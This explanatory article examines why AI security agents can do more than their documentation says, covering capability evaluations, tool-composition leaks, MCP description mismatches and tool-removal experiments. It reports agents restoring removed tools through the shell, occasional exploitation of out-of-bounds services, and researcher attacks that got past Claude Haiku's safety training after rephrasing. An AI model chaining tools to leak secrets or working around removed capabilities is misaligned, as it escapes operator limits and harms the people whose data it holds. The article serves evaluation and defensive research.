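# Why AI agents can do more in cybersecurity than their documentation says

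## What an agent's documentation covers and what it means to exceed it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal by using other software. Companies sell agents for office work, programming and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity agent may search a program for flaws, check whether an intruder could exploit one, and help write the repair. The same skills would be equally useful to an intruder, so developers and governments test agents for them and publish some of the results. Agents have sometimes done more on security tasks than the published material led people to expect, and sometimes much less.

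### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). A tool here is a function that the model can call.

In an invented example, the nightly backup of a small library's catalogue has stopped working, and the librarian asks an agent for the date of the last good one. The agent has three tools: one lists the files in a folder, one returns the text of a file, and one runs a short Python program and returns its output. The model receives the librarian's question and a sentence about each tool, and it replies with a request to list the files in the log folder. The model can only produce text, so the program around it, called the scaffold, picks out the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. There are 300 log files.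 The model requests the newest, which holds only an error message, and then writes a small program to search all 300 for the word "completed". The program crashes because the older files are compressed. The scaffold passes the crash message back, and the model writes a second version that unpacks the files first, which prints 14 March.

The model chose the steps and wrote both programs. The tools connected it to the computer. The scaffold passed messages between them, kept the record, and would have ended the run if it had gone on too long. In *How coding agents work*, Willison goes through the same exchange with a tool that looks up the weather, and says a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code. He ranks tools that run code as the most powerful of those that coding agents commonly have.

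It is harder to say how much each part matters. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents and define an agent as a model plus a harness (in practice, nearly the same as a scaffold). The smallest agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and one command-line tool, while Claude Code, a commercial product from Anthropic, has 43 tools. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's makers report scores on a standard programming test in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues warn that these figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. The comparison is therefore rough, but it does show that the length of an agent's tool list is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

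Agents for security work have the same construction. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) traces the change from early systems, which suggested next steps to a human tester, to newer ones that carry out the steps themselves. (Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find the weak points.)

### How testers measure security skill

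In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the tester hides a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent passes by recovering it. Marking is easy because the string is either right or wrong. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, from high-school to professional level, on subjects such as web applications and cryptography.

Most CTF tasks test one skill at a time, and they also lack realism, complexity, and defenders who monitor the network, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A cyber range supplies some of this by simulating a network on which an agent has to link many steps together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*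 estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. The designers of such a range plant an attack path, a sequence of weaknesses that leads to the goal. AISI's ranges at that time also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on one showed that a model could attack a small, weakly defended network, but not how it would do against a better-defended one.

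Every attempt also has a token budget, which caps how many tokens the model may read and write. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. The budget runs out quickly because a language model stores nothing between steps, so the scaffold has to resend the whole conversation each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and a total of 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 over n steps. Seventy steps take about 2.5 million tokens, if all the repeated text counts. AISI allowed 2.5 million on its easier CTF tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones, one of those ranges, when it hit the limit.

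Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or scaffolds, a larger budget, or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a developer publishes and the score somebody later gets from the same model with better elicitation. The capability ceiling is the highest score the model could reach under any realistic elicitation, and nobody can try them all. A published score is therefore a lower bound on what the agent can do. OpenAI includes this warning with its GPT-5 results and says that longer runs, extra training and different scaffolds, among other things, might raise them.

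The bound applies only to the tasks in the test, though. Solutions to public challenges may have been published, and a model trained on some of them could score well and still be of little use on an unfamiliar network.

### What people call documentation

The word covers at least three sorts of text, with different authors and different readers.

A tool description is a line or a few lines that a programmer writes for the model. It gives the tool's name, the input it needs and the result it returns. In Willison's weather example, it is one sentence with a function name and a slot for a city. The programmer only has to help the model call the tool correctly, and so has no reason to work out what the tool could do in combination with others. For a tool that runs code, no description could list every possible use. Suppose the library agent's third tool were described as "runs a Python program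 and returns what it prints". That description would cover unpacking compressed files, the step that solved the problem, but wouldn't mention it.

The company that sells an agent writes its product pages for customers, and these pages list the jobs the agent is intended for. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one level of access, Daybreak Blue, for work such as secure code review, malware analysis and incident response, and another, Daybreak Red, for authorised vulnerability research and security testing with specially trained models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* has a table of access levels, what changes at each level and the intended uses. Buyers can learn from the table what the company permits and recommends, but not how often the model succeeds at malware analysis or on what sort of malware. A list of jobs can therefore mislead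 readers by omitting work that the agent does well or including work at which it regularly fails.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results, for the researchers, officials and security staff who have to judge the risks. Cybersecurity is one topic among many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, covers health advice, factual errors and much else before its chapter on dangerous capabilities, which begins on page 71. The assessment of these capabilities produces a rating, and OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds named High and Critical. For this model, the card explains, Critical means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

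A card contains far more detail than a product page, but its figures need careful reading. For the GPT-5 challenges, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each task and reported pass@12, which counts a task as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of succeeding at least once in twelve independent tries, so anyone who mistakes pass@12 for the single-try success rate will overrate the agent. But a card cannot include tools and scaffolds that customers build after the release. A card can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from a wrongly configured test.

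### Three ways to exceed it

An undescribed action is something an agent does that no tool description mentions. The library agent performed one with its second Python program, and most agents that can run code will eventually perform one. An evaluator can learn very little from an undescribed action without knowing what it achieved.

An agent may also score higher than its developer reported. To show this, a comparison must keep everything else the same, including the tasks, the measure and the number of attempts. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a small-network scenario in the tests for its system card, then succeeded once when OpenAI later ran 30 attempts. The agent need not have changed between the two tests, because if its true success rate is one in 30, it would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

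Or the agent may reach the goal by a route that the test's designers did not plan. Suppose the library problem were turned into a test of searching logs, and an agent solved it by looking at the dates on the backup files. It would get full marks, but the designers would have learned nothing about its skill with logs. AISI reported something similar in December 2026 after tests on Zero Energy, a range with no planted path. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that the models were "identifying attack paths that we did not intentionally place for it to find".

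Evidence that an agent exceeds its documentation in one of these ways doesn't show that it does so in the others. With a bigger token budget, an agent can beat its published score while using clearly documented tools and following the path the task's designers planted. It can also leave that path and score no better than before.

Documentation is always incomplete, so it is mostly trivial to say that an agent can take actions its documentation doesn't describe. The leaflet that comes with a kitchen knife also omits most of what the knife will cut. The gap matters when somebody relies on the document to make a decision. OpenAI concluded from its tests that the GPT-5 models fell below its threshold for high cyber risk. Its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level came seven months later, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). If the tests had understated GPT-5's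 ability by enough, the public would have spent those months using a model without the protections that its real ability called for.

Access depends on ratings too. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would at first get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. Defenders also base their plans on assumptions about what an attacker's software can do. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The centre's Peter Haigh added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. A product page that overstates an agent's abilities can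 also do harm, because a firm that believes it may dismiss the human testers it still needs.

### Ability and authority

An agent may be able to do more than it has authority to do, meaning more than somebody has permitted. Suppose the librarian had told the agent to look only in the log folder. Its file-reading tool can open any file on the computer, including the staff pay records. If the agent opened those records, it would exceed its authority while using the tool exactly as described. When it unpacked the old logs, it went beyond the tool descriptions but stayed within its authority.

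Testers can measure an agent's ability to break into a system separately from its restraint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for authorised security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. In a companion test that included an out-of-bounds service, the model refrained from exploiting the service 99.93% of the time, and every time when it also had safety instructions. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the high rate of restraint does not show that the model lacked the skill to break in. A rate of seven lapses in 10,000 would also lead to repeated lapses by an agent in constant use.

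Confusing an agent's ability with its authority can make it look weaker than it is. If a model refuses a task in a test of ability, the refusal counts as a failure and lowers the score, even if the model could have done the task. OpenAI's testers partly avoid this by training "helpful-only" versions of a model, which do not refuse, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off.

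Operators usually grant authority one tool at a time, without covering what the tools can do together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes sequences in which every call is permitted but the sequence as a whole gives the agent more access than anyone meant to grant. The library agent might be allowed to read the member list and to send e-mail, though nobody agreed to let it e-mail that list to a stranger.

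## Why combined tools can do more than their descriptions say

Programmers describe each tool separately, but an agent uses tools in sequence and can feed the result of one call into the next. This is how the library agent could e-mail the member list to a stranger. There are several theoretical reasons to expect surprises like this, and in 2026 researchers looked for them in the code of real tools and agents.

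### Counting the sequences

An agent that has 10 tools and makes 20 calls has 10 choices at each step, which gives 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer listing a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years to list them all.

That number covers only which tool the agent calls, not the input it gives the tool. The library's log folder holds 300 files, so the agent can call the file-reading tool in 300 different ways without looking outside that folder. If each of the 10 tools had 300 possible inputs, the count for 20 steps would rise to about 3 × 10⁶⁹.

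There are too many possible sequences of tool calls for any document to list, so a list of an agent's tools doesn't show everything the agent can do with them. A document meant to bound the agent's abilities has to state limits that hold for every sequence. For example, "this agent has no network connection" would, if true, rule out an enormous number of sequences at once. The rules of chess similarly fit on a page and cover every possible game, because they state what each piece may do. The number of sequences doesn't show that the agent is powerful, since nearly all of them are useless, such as reading the same file 20 times.

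The tool list is even less informative when it includes a general command line or an interpreter, because these tools run whatever program the agent writes. The agent can write programs to search, copy, compress and send data, which are jobs that other agents have separate tools for. It can also save a program and run it again later. The saved program is in effect a new tool, and sometimes it replaces one that the operator removed.

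When an agent's only tool is a command line, as with Mini-SWE-Agent, a description of the tool is far less useful to a reader than a description of the agent's environment. The environment includes which files and accounts the agent can reach, what software the computer has, whether the agent has internet access and how long it may run.

### Whether a program could check every sequence

If people can't list an agent's possible sequences, perhaps a program could check whether any of them leads to a forbidden result. Computer scientists asked a closely related question about operating systems half a century ago.

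*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table. Each row stands for a subject (a user or program), and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object, such as the right to read or own it. Commands change the table when certain rights are already in place. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it. Every command consists of a few basic operations. Langweg's *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model* lists six kinds of operation: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object.

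The safety question is whether a particular subject could ever acquire a particular right to an object, given a starting table. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system of this kind.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines their proof, which uses the permissions table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Rights in the table's cells stand for the symbols in the machine's memory. Commands carry out the machine's moves, and when it needs more memory, a command creates a new subject. The forbidden right appears in the table only if the machine reaches the end of its program. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore also tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

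The theorem rules out a single method that works for all systems, but many particular systems still allow a definite answer. Harrison and colleagues identified restricted cases in which a method exists. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that can be checked in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. But the question has no general answer even for monotonic systems, whose commands can add rights but never remove them, according to a Purdue University lecture, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, the first in a proof about a restricted class of systems.

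The theorem only partly applies to agents. Its proof requires unlimited steps and a table that can grow without limit, while a real agent stops when its token budget runs out. If an agent can make at most 20 calls, each of limited length, a checker could in principle finish trying every sequence. The obstacle is the 3,000 years of checking, not undecidability. The 1976 result therefore doesn't prove that nobody can set a limit on an agent's abilities.

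Approving each permission separately doesn't show what an agent can do by using them in sequence. A designer can get a definite answer by making the system simple enough to analyze. For example, if the library agent runs on a computer with no network connection, the designer can tell that it can't e-mail the member list to anybody without checking 10²⁰ sequences.

### Unintended machines

In the permissions model, every command works exactly as its designer intended. Real software also has flaws, and *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a theoretical account of what happens when somebody exploits one. Dullien notes that the exploit is a central concept in computer security and that the field had no good theory of it. The table of contents of his earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), lists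 the main ideas: the states a designer intends, the states the processor can be in, "weird states", and input that acts as instructions.

The designer of a ticket machine has a few states in mind: waiting for a customer, showing a price, taking payment, and printing. The software runs on a general-purpose processor, whose memory can hold vastly more patterns than those states require. Normally the program keeps to the intended patterns, but a flaw may let an unusual input push the memory into a pattern that matches none of them, called a weird state. The program then keeps applying its ordinary operations to data the designer never expected. An attacker who works out how each further input changes the memory can use inputs as instructions to program a machine that the designer didn't intend to build.

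Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* describes exploitation as finding and programming a weird machine inside the target. A commentary in Communications of the ACM adds that the most effective techniques reuse the target's own mechanisms. The attacker may therefore need to bring very little code.

This account applies directly when an agent attacks a flawed program, since writing an exploit means programming the unintended machine. Much of the machinery the attack uses is part of the target, so the agent's tool list is a poor guide to the outcome.

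Dullien's theory applies to an agent's own tools only as an analogy. In both cases, the designer has a few uses in mind and the parts permit many more. But the library agent can leak the member list without a flaw or weird state in any of its tools. The remedy also differs, because a programmer can repair a flaw, whereas the library needs its agent both to read the list and to send email, so somebody has to restrict the combination. The theory doesn't imply that every program is exploitable, since the paper's title and the talk both include code that is provably unexploitable.

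### Why small gains can bring sudden success

A harmful sequence matters only if an agent can complete it, and for long sequences, small changes in the agent's reliability at each step can greatly change its chance of doing so. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated network The Last Ones. If the agent succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the attack is *p*³². The table gives the chance of completion for several values of *p*, both without retries and with one retry allowed for each failed step.

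| Success rate at each step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A developer who tests single steps might see a new model improve from 95% to 99% and consider the gain minor. Without retries, that gain raises the success rate for the full attack from about one in five attempts to almost three in four. At the other end of the table, an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps completes the attack about once in 1,300 attempts. A test of ten attempts would almost certainly record no successes, and readers could easily conclude that the agent was nowhere near able to complete the attack.

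These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Agents can retry, as the library agent did when its first program crashed, and the last column shows how much one retry can help. That column assumes the second try has the same chance of success as the first, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. Some mistakes also can't be undone, because they crash the target or alert a defender, and every retry uses some of the token budget.

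Steps aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands a network's layout at the start is likely to fail at many later steps for the same reason. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 95% of its runs and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its success rate would be 95% both at each step and for the whole attack, but the formula would give 19% for the whole attack.

The formula can also overestimate the agent's chance of success. If the agent manages one of the 32 steps only 10% of the time, its overall success rate can't exceed 10%, however much it improves at the other 31. The calculation therefore shows how a small gain could produce a sudden success, but it doesn't predict any particular model's results. It also applies only if the agent knows which 32 steps to take.

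### Where descriptions and code disagree

This assumes that tool descriptions are accurate as far as they go, but some are not. In *ACaM*, a paper from Pennsylvania State University and IBM about deriving an agent's abilities from its code, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) put the rate of divergence between description and tool at 10% to 13% of cases. They took the two ends of that range from different studies, which counted different things.

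Both studies looked at servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools.

The 10% comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 2,170 of the tools had no description. For each of the rest, they gave a language model the description and the relevant code. They asked it in one prompt whether the two agreed and in another whether they disagreed, and had it make a final decision if its answers conflicted. They found 1,907 mismatches this way, which is 9.93% of all the tools or 11.20% of those with a description.

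To see how far they could trust the model, they checked 400 of its verdicts by hand, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent". It had wrongly flagged eight tools and wrongly cleared five. Five errors in 200 sounds negligible, but the model cleared about 15,100 tools in the full study. At the same error rate it would have missed nearly 380 mismatches, and the true rate would be about 13% of the tools with descriptions. (Five errors are too few to make that estimate a firm one.)

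The 13% is a share of servers, not of tool descriptions, and comes from *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers graded 10,240 servers by how fully the documentation covered the functions in the code, and 1,393 (13.6%) had coverage below 80%. They used each project's README and manifest files as documentation, not the short text about each tool that a model receives. They also disregarded features that were documented but missing from the code, and they published no error rate for their method.

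When Shi and colleagues rebuilt that method and tried it on 197 real mismatches, it detected 90, while their own method detected 192. The comparison favours their method because they drew the test cases from its verdicts, and their rebuilt version may also be worse than the original. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that 13.6% is precise.

So the range "10% to 13%" combines a rate for tools with a rate for servers. Shi and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 35% of servers, since a server with many tools counts even if only one description is bad.

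The direction of the mismatches matters more than their rate in judging whether agents can do more than their documentation says. The most common type in that study, at 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that overstated what the tool's code could do. For example, the description of one tool for placing financial orders mentioned a confirmation prompt, but the code placed the order without one. That is dangerous, but it doesn't give the agent an additional ability. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside service, made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.5% of all the tools. Even if every mismatch other than overclaiming involved some additional ability, only 6.4% of all the tools would be affected. These are rough bounds, because the study counted each tool only under its main type and some tools had more than one problem.

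However, some of the undeclared behaviour was serious. One tool that was supposed to repeat a message also returned a secret key. Another tool uploaded documents elsewhere, although its description suggested that it converted them on the user's own computer.

However, the agent usually doesn't know about such behaviour either. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how people write tool descriptions, treats a tool's code as hidden from the model, so the model's choice of tool depends mostly on how well the description fits the request. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports experiments in which agents often chose and ran tools based on the description alone, and two kinds of attack with misleading descriptions succeeded more than 70% of the time. An agent can trigger an undeclared upload by accident when it converts a document, but it can't plan to use the upload function unless it can read the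 tool's code or happens to notice the effects. Inaccurate descriptions are therefore a good explanation for accidental leaks but a weak one for agents that pursue a goal further than anyone expected. Combinations of accurately described tools are a more likely explanation for that behaviour.

### Deriving abilities from the code

Santra and colleagues illustrate such a combination with three tools. One reads an API key, a kind of password for programs, and stores it in memory that the tools share. Another writes the shared memory to a log file. The last uploads the log to an outside debugging service. Each tool does an ordinary job, but together they send the key to a service that doesn't need it, and none of their descriptions mentions this.

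Their program, ACaM, looks for such routes without relying on the descriptions. They explain it with an even smaller agent, with one tool that fetches news and another that synchronises the user's preferences. ACaM first maps the code, including every channel data can pass through, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. The access token for the news service counts as secret because its name marks it as a credential.

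Next, ACaM traces how the data moves. The news tool copies its token into the shared memory, so ACaM raises that memory's label from internal to secret. The preferences tool sends the contents of the shared memory to a server, so it may be sending out a secret.

ACaM then fills in a form for each tool, with 19 properties such as "reads a secret", "may leak a secret" and "executes generated code". Code analysis settles most of them, and a language model handles those that depend on meaning. For instance, a program may behave differently depending on the user's role or language, but only the check on role is likely to be about permissions. The model can't change anything the code analysis has established. It can also give conditional answers, such as that the preferences tool leaks nothing *unless* another tool puts a secret into the shared memory. ACaM rechecks these conditions until no answer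 changes. In the example, the news tool does put a secret there, and a search of the finished map returns the whole route from the token to the preferences server.

Santra and colleagues tested the method on 24 agents they had labelled by hand, including 14 in which they had planted a hidden leak. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ACaM scored 0.983 for identifying properties and 0.934 without its language model. Language models alone scored 0.814, even counting only the best of 12 set-ups for each agent. The researchers designed both the leaks and the detector, which could have inflated the scores, so their test on unaltered agents is more interesting.

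They ran ACaM on 43 of these, which averaged about six tools each. It found 123 paths in the two most severe categories. In 107 of them, outside input could lead the agent to run code chosen by someone else, and the other 16 exposed a password or other secret. The researchers read all 123 and confirmed that each exists in the code.

ACaM also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, but only a second language model checked those. Almost all (1,692) were openings for indirect prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a web page, contains instructions that the agent may follow. Nearly any agent that reads web pages has such an opening, so the larger number is weak evidence about combinations of tools.

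A single tool that runs code is enough to create a severe path, so not all of the 123 are cases of harmless tools combining into something harmful. And because 107 of them end in running code, they raise the problem of the general interpreter again. ACaM can report that an agent is able to run a program that somebody else has influenced, but it can't list everything that program might do.

Running the tools gives stronger evidence than reading them. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed a fake password in a file that a tool had no legitimate reason to open. They counted a case only if the tool disclosed the file when it ran without restrictions, and if it still did its normal job but did not disclose the password when they confined it to the files it needed. They confirmed 150 cases, although 14 rest on other signs, such as a change to a file, rather than on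 the password appearing.

In one case, two tools together did what neither could do alone. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had one tool that added files to a list of pending changes and another that displayed those changes. In a version that the maintainers have since fixed, an agent could reveal a file from outside the project by adding it with the first tool and then displaying the pending changes with the second. Huang and colleagues didn't search systematically for chains across tools, so the 150 cases don't show how common such chains are.

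### From a path in the code to a finished attack

A code audit shows what an agent's tools make possible, but not what the agent would do. For the agent to use a path, the path has to be open on the system where the agent runs, and the agent has to find it and complete every step.

A path that exists in the code may not be usable in practice. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues 19 problems with the way servers register and announce their tools, including tools that exist in the code but that no agent can use. In a framework for building MCP servers, Li and colleagues found an undocumented function that can shut down any running program, but a function in a framework is not automatically a tool that an agent can call.

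Once a secret or untrusted text has reached the model, ACaM deliberately treats every tool the model can call as a possible next destination, even if no model would make that call. It also ignores code that cleans up dangerous input. Both choices can add paths that don't matter in practice. ACaM can also miss paths when a program determines a file's name only while running, so the count of 123 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what these agents could do.

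To show that some of the paths were open, Santra and colleagues built ten working attacks on nine of the agents, using local copies and invented data. All ten succeeded when the agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with little safety training. Nine worked on the first attempt, and the tenth, which retrieved different customers' records by guessing, worked in two of four attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model with much more safety training, blocked the crude versions, but all ten worked after the researchers rephrased them. They didn't try larger models.

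The ten attacks are good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but poor evidence of what the agents would discover by themselves, because people who already knew the path designed each one. In at least two of them, the agent's software runs the attacker's code while starting up, before the model has made any decision, so a very weak model would be as exposed as a strong one.

There is less evidence on finding paths. Santra and colleagues asked language models to trace the planted leaks by reading source code. The models were good at naming the secret and where it left the system, but they failed to give the full chain between them in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. The models also tended to stop after finding one path, even when several led to the same place.

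Unlike a model reading code, a working agent usually can't see how its tools work inside, which makes chains harder to find, but it gets a result after every call and can change course, which makes them easier to find. The 40% therefore doesn't estimate how often a working agent would miss a chain. Huang and colleagues don't estimate this either, because their tests begin when the agent makes the call. Only tests that give an agent a goal and let it choose the route can measure how often it finds a chain.

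An agent must both find a path and complete it, so the probabilities of the two multiply. If an agent finds an open path in one attempt out of five and then completes the 32 steps 38% of the time, the figure for 97% reliability per step without retries, it succeeds in 7.6% of attempts. An audit of the code would record this path as present. An evaluator who made five attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who made a hundred would almost certainly succeed at least once.

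## Experiments that change the tools an agent is given

Researchers can test whether an agent's abilities come mainly from its list of tools by giving the same model the same tasks with different tools. If they do, removing a tool should remove the ability it was meant to provide. Because the agent chooses how to do each task, these experiments also give some evidence on whether agents find combinations of tools that nobody pointed out to them, which code audits leave open.

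### Removing a tool but leaving the program

The most detailed test of removing tools comes from a network of government AI institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran cybersecurity tests on two openly released models, called Model E and Model F. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and cared less about the scores.

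The experiments used two public sets of CTF tasks, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder, professional-level tasks). Each agent had ten attempts at every task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools that included a command line and a Python interpreter. In one set of runs with all the tools, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its InterCode attempts and Model F in about 57%. On Cybench, their success rates were 10% and 8%.

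The testers then removed either the Python tool or the command-line tools from the scaffold, but left both programs installed on the computer. They didn't change the instructions, so the agents read about a tool they no longer had and sometimes tried to call it. This is like the librarian deleting the Python tool from her agent's list but leaving Python on the computer, along with a command line that could start it.

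When the Python tool was missing, both models started Python from the command line. When the command line was missing, they wrote Python programs that ran commands, which Python can do with its built-in modules. Model F also used the text editor nearly twice as often without the command line, and Model E used it seven times as often.

Success rates fell only slightly, and a statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from removing any single tool. Losing the command line lowered Model E's success rate more than Model F's, but the analysis could easily have missed this difference because it allowed the two models to respond differently to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but not to missing tools. The margins of error were also wide. On Cybench, the agents already failed about nine times in ten, so their success rates had very little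 room to fall.

The agents used many more tokens to reach these scores. On InterCode, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens to Model E's total and 372 million to Model F's, which Seah and colleagues report as 13-fold and 120-fold increases.

The multiples don't fit Seah and colleagues' other results. If 372 million tokens is 120 times Model F's normal use, its 790 normal attempts used about 3 million tokens in total, or under 4,000 each. But they found that Model F used up its whole budget in around 4% of cases on InterCode. Even if they meant 4% of the failed attempts, those 14 or so attempts alone would have used about 34 million tokens. The 13-fold figure for Model E has the same problem, to a lesser degree. Perhaps the two calculations counted different kinds of token. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

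Even so, working around a missing tool can take far more tokens, so an agent tested on a tight budget may run out before it finishes. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the agent can't do the task without the tool.

The experiment was also easy for the agents, because each of the two tools could do most of what the other did. Seah and colleagues recommend harsher tests, such as uninstalling Python completely or preventing Python programs from running commands. Those would show whether an agent can cope without a function, whereas this experiment removed only one of two ways to perform it. An operator who deletes a tool from the list as a safety measure likewise removes only one way to perform a function if the agent still has a general-purpose tool.

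### Budgets and repeated attempts

The institutes also tested whether larger token budgets helped, by calculating how many of the finished runs would still have succeeded under smaller budgets, starting at 10,000 tokens. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model F succeeded in over half of its InterCode attempts within 125,000 tokens. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, though the institutes had no 5-million-token results for Model F on Cybench.

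Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it used much of its budget repeating itself. In 55% of its attempts, it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. Once, it wrote in two successive turns, in identical words, that it was giving up. Model F, by contrast, abandoned roughly 40% of its failed attempts, often with most of its token budget unused.

This plateau may be specific to these two models and these tasks, since AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau as seven models used more compute on longer attacks.

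Repeating a task made more difference than extending it. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks (57%) in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39 (49%). A single attempt at one of these tasks would show little about whether the model can solve it.

Luck can also distort a comparison of tools. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, with or without a particular tool. If a tester runs the task once with the tool and once without, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the agent will succeed only with the tool and so appear to need it. The institutes reduced this risk somewhat by running each task ten times, and they found that the uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank little after five attempts.

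Faults in the tests contributed to some of the agents' failures. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable agent could probably have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do.

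Other failures were plainly the models' own. A model that can replace a missing tool in one run may call a tool that doesn't exist in another. In a third of its attempts, Model F called a nonexistent tool, usually one it named "unknown". Model E did this in only 2% of its attempts, but with odder names, including "person in charge".

### Adding a specialised toolkit

A command line lets an agent run almost any security program, provided it writes the command correctly. Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, offers more than 2,000 packages of tools. *KaliBench* (2026) points out that a misspelt option or two inputs in the wrong order can make a command fail. An agent that knows what to do next may therefore still be unable to do it.

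Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built the Incalmo toolkit to remove this obstacle. The model chooses a broad task, such as scanning part of a network or moving to another machine, and software written for that task works out the commands and runs them. Other parts of the toolkit record the network's layout and the machines and passwords the agent has obtained. The model can look these up when it needs them, so they don't fill up its conversation.

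*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested the toolkit on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. An attack counted as a success if it obtained at least one important machine or piece of data. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 37 networks with the toolkit, but on only 3 with an ordinary command line and a prompt written with an expert's help.

Singer and colleagues examined the command-line agents' failures and found that the agents correctly carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. The agents also pursued irrelevant ideas and filled their conversations with old output. With Incalmo, even a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on most of the networks, so the toolkit mattered more than model size on this test.

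Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an automated attack program with a library of over 1,000 actions but no language model. It largely failed on the ten test networks, so a long list of tools wouldn't have been enough. Incalmo combined reliable actions with a language model that could choose among them.

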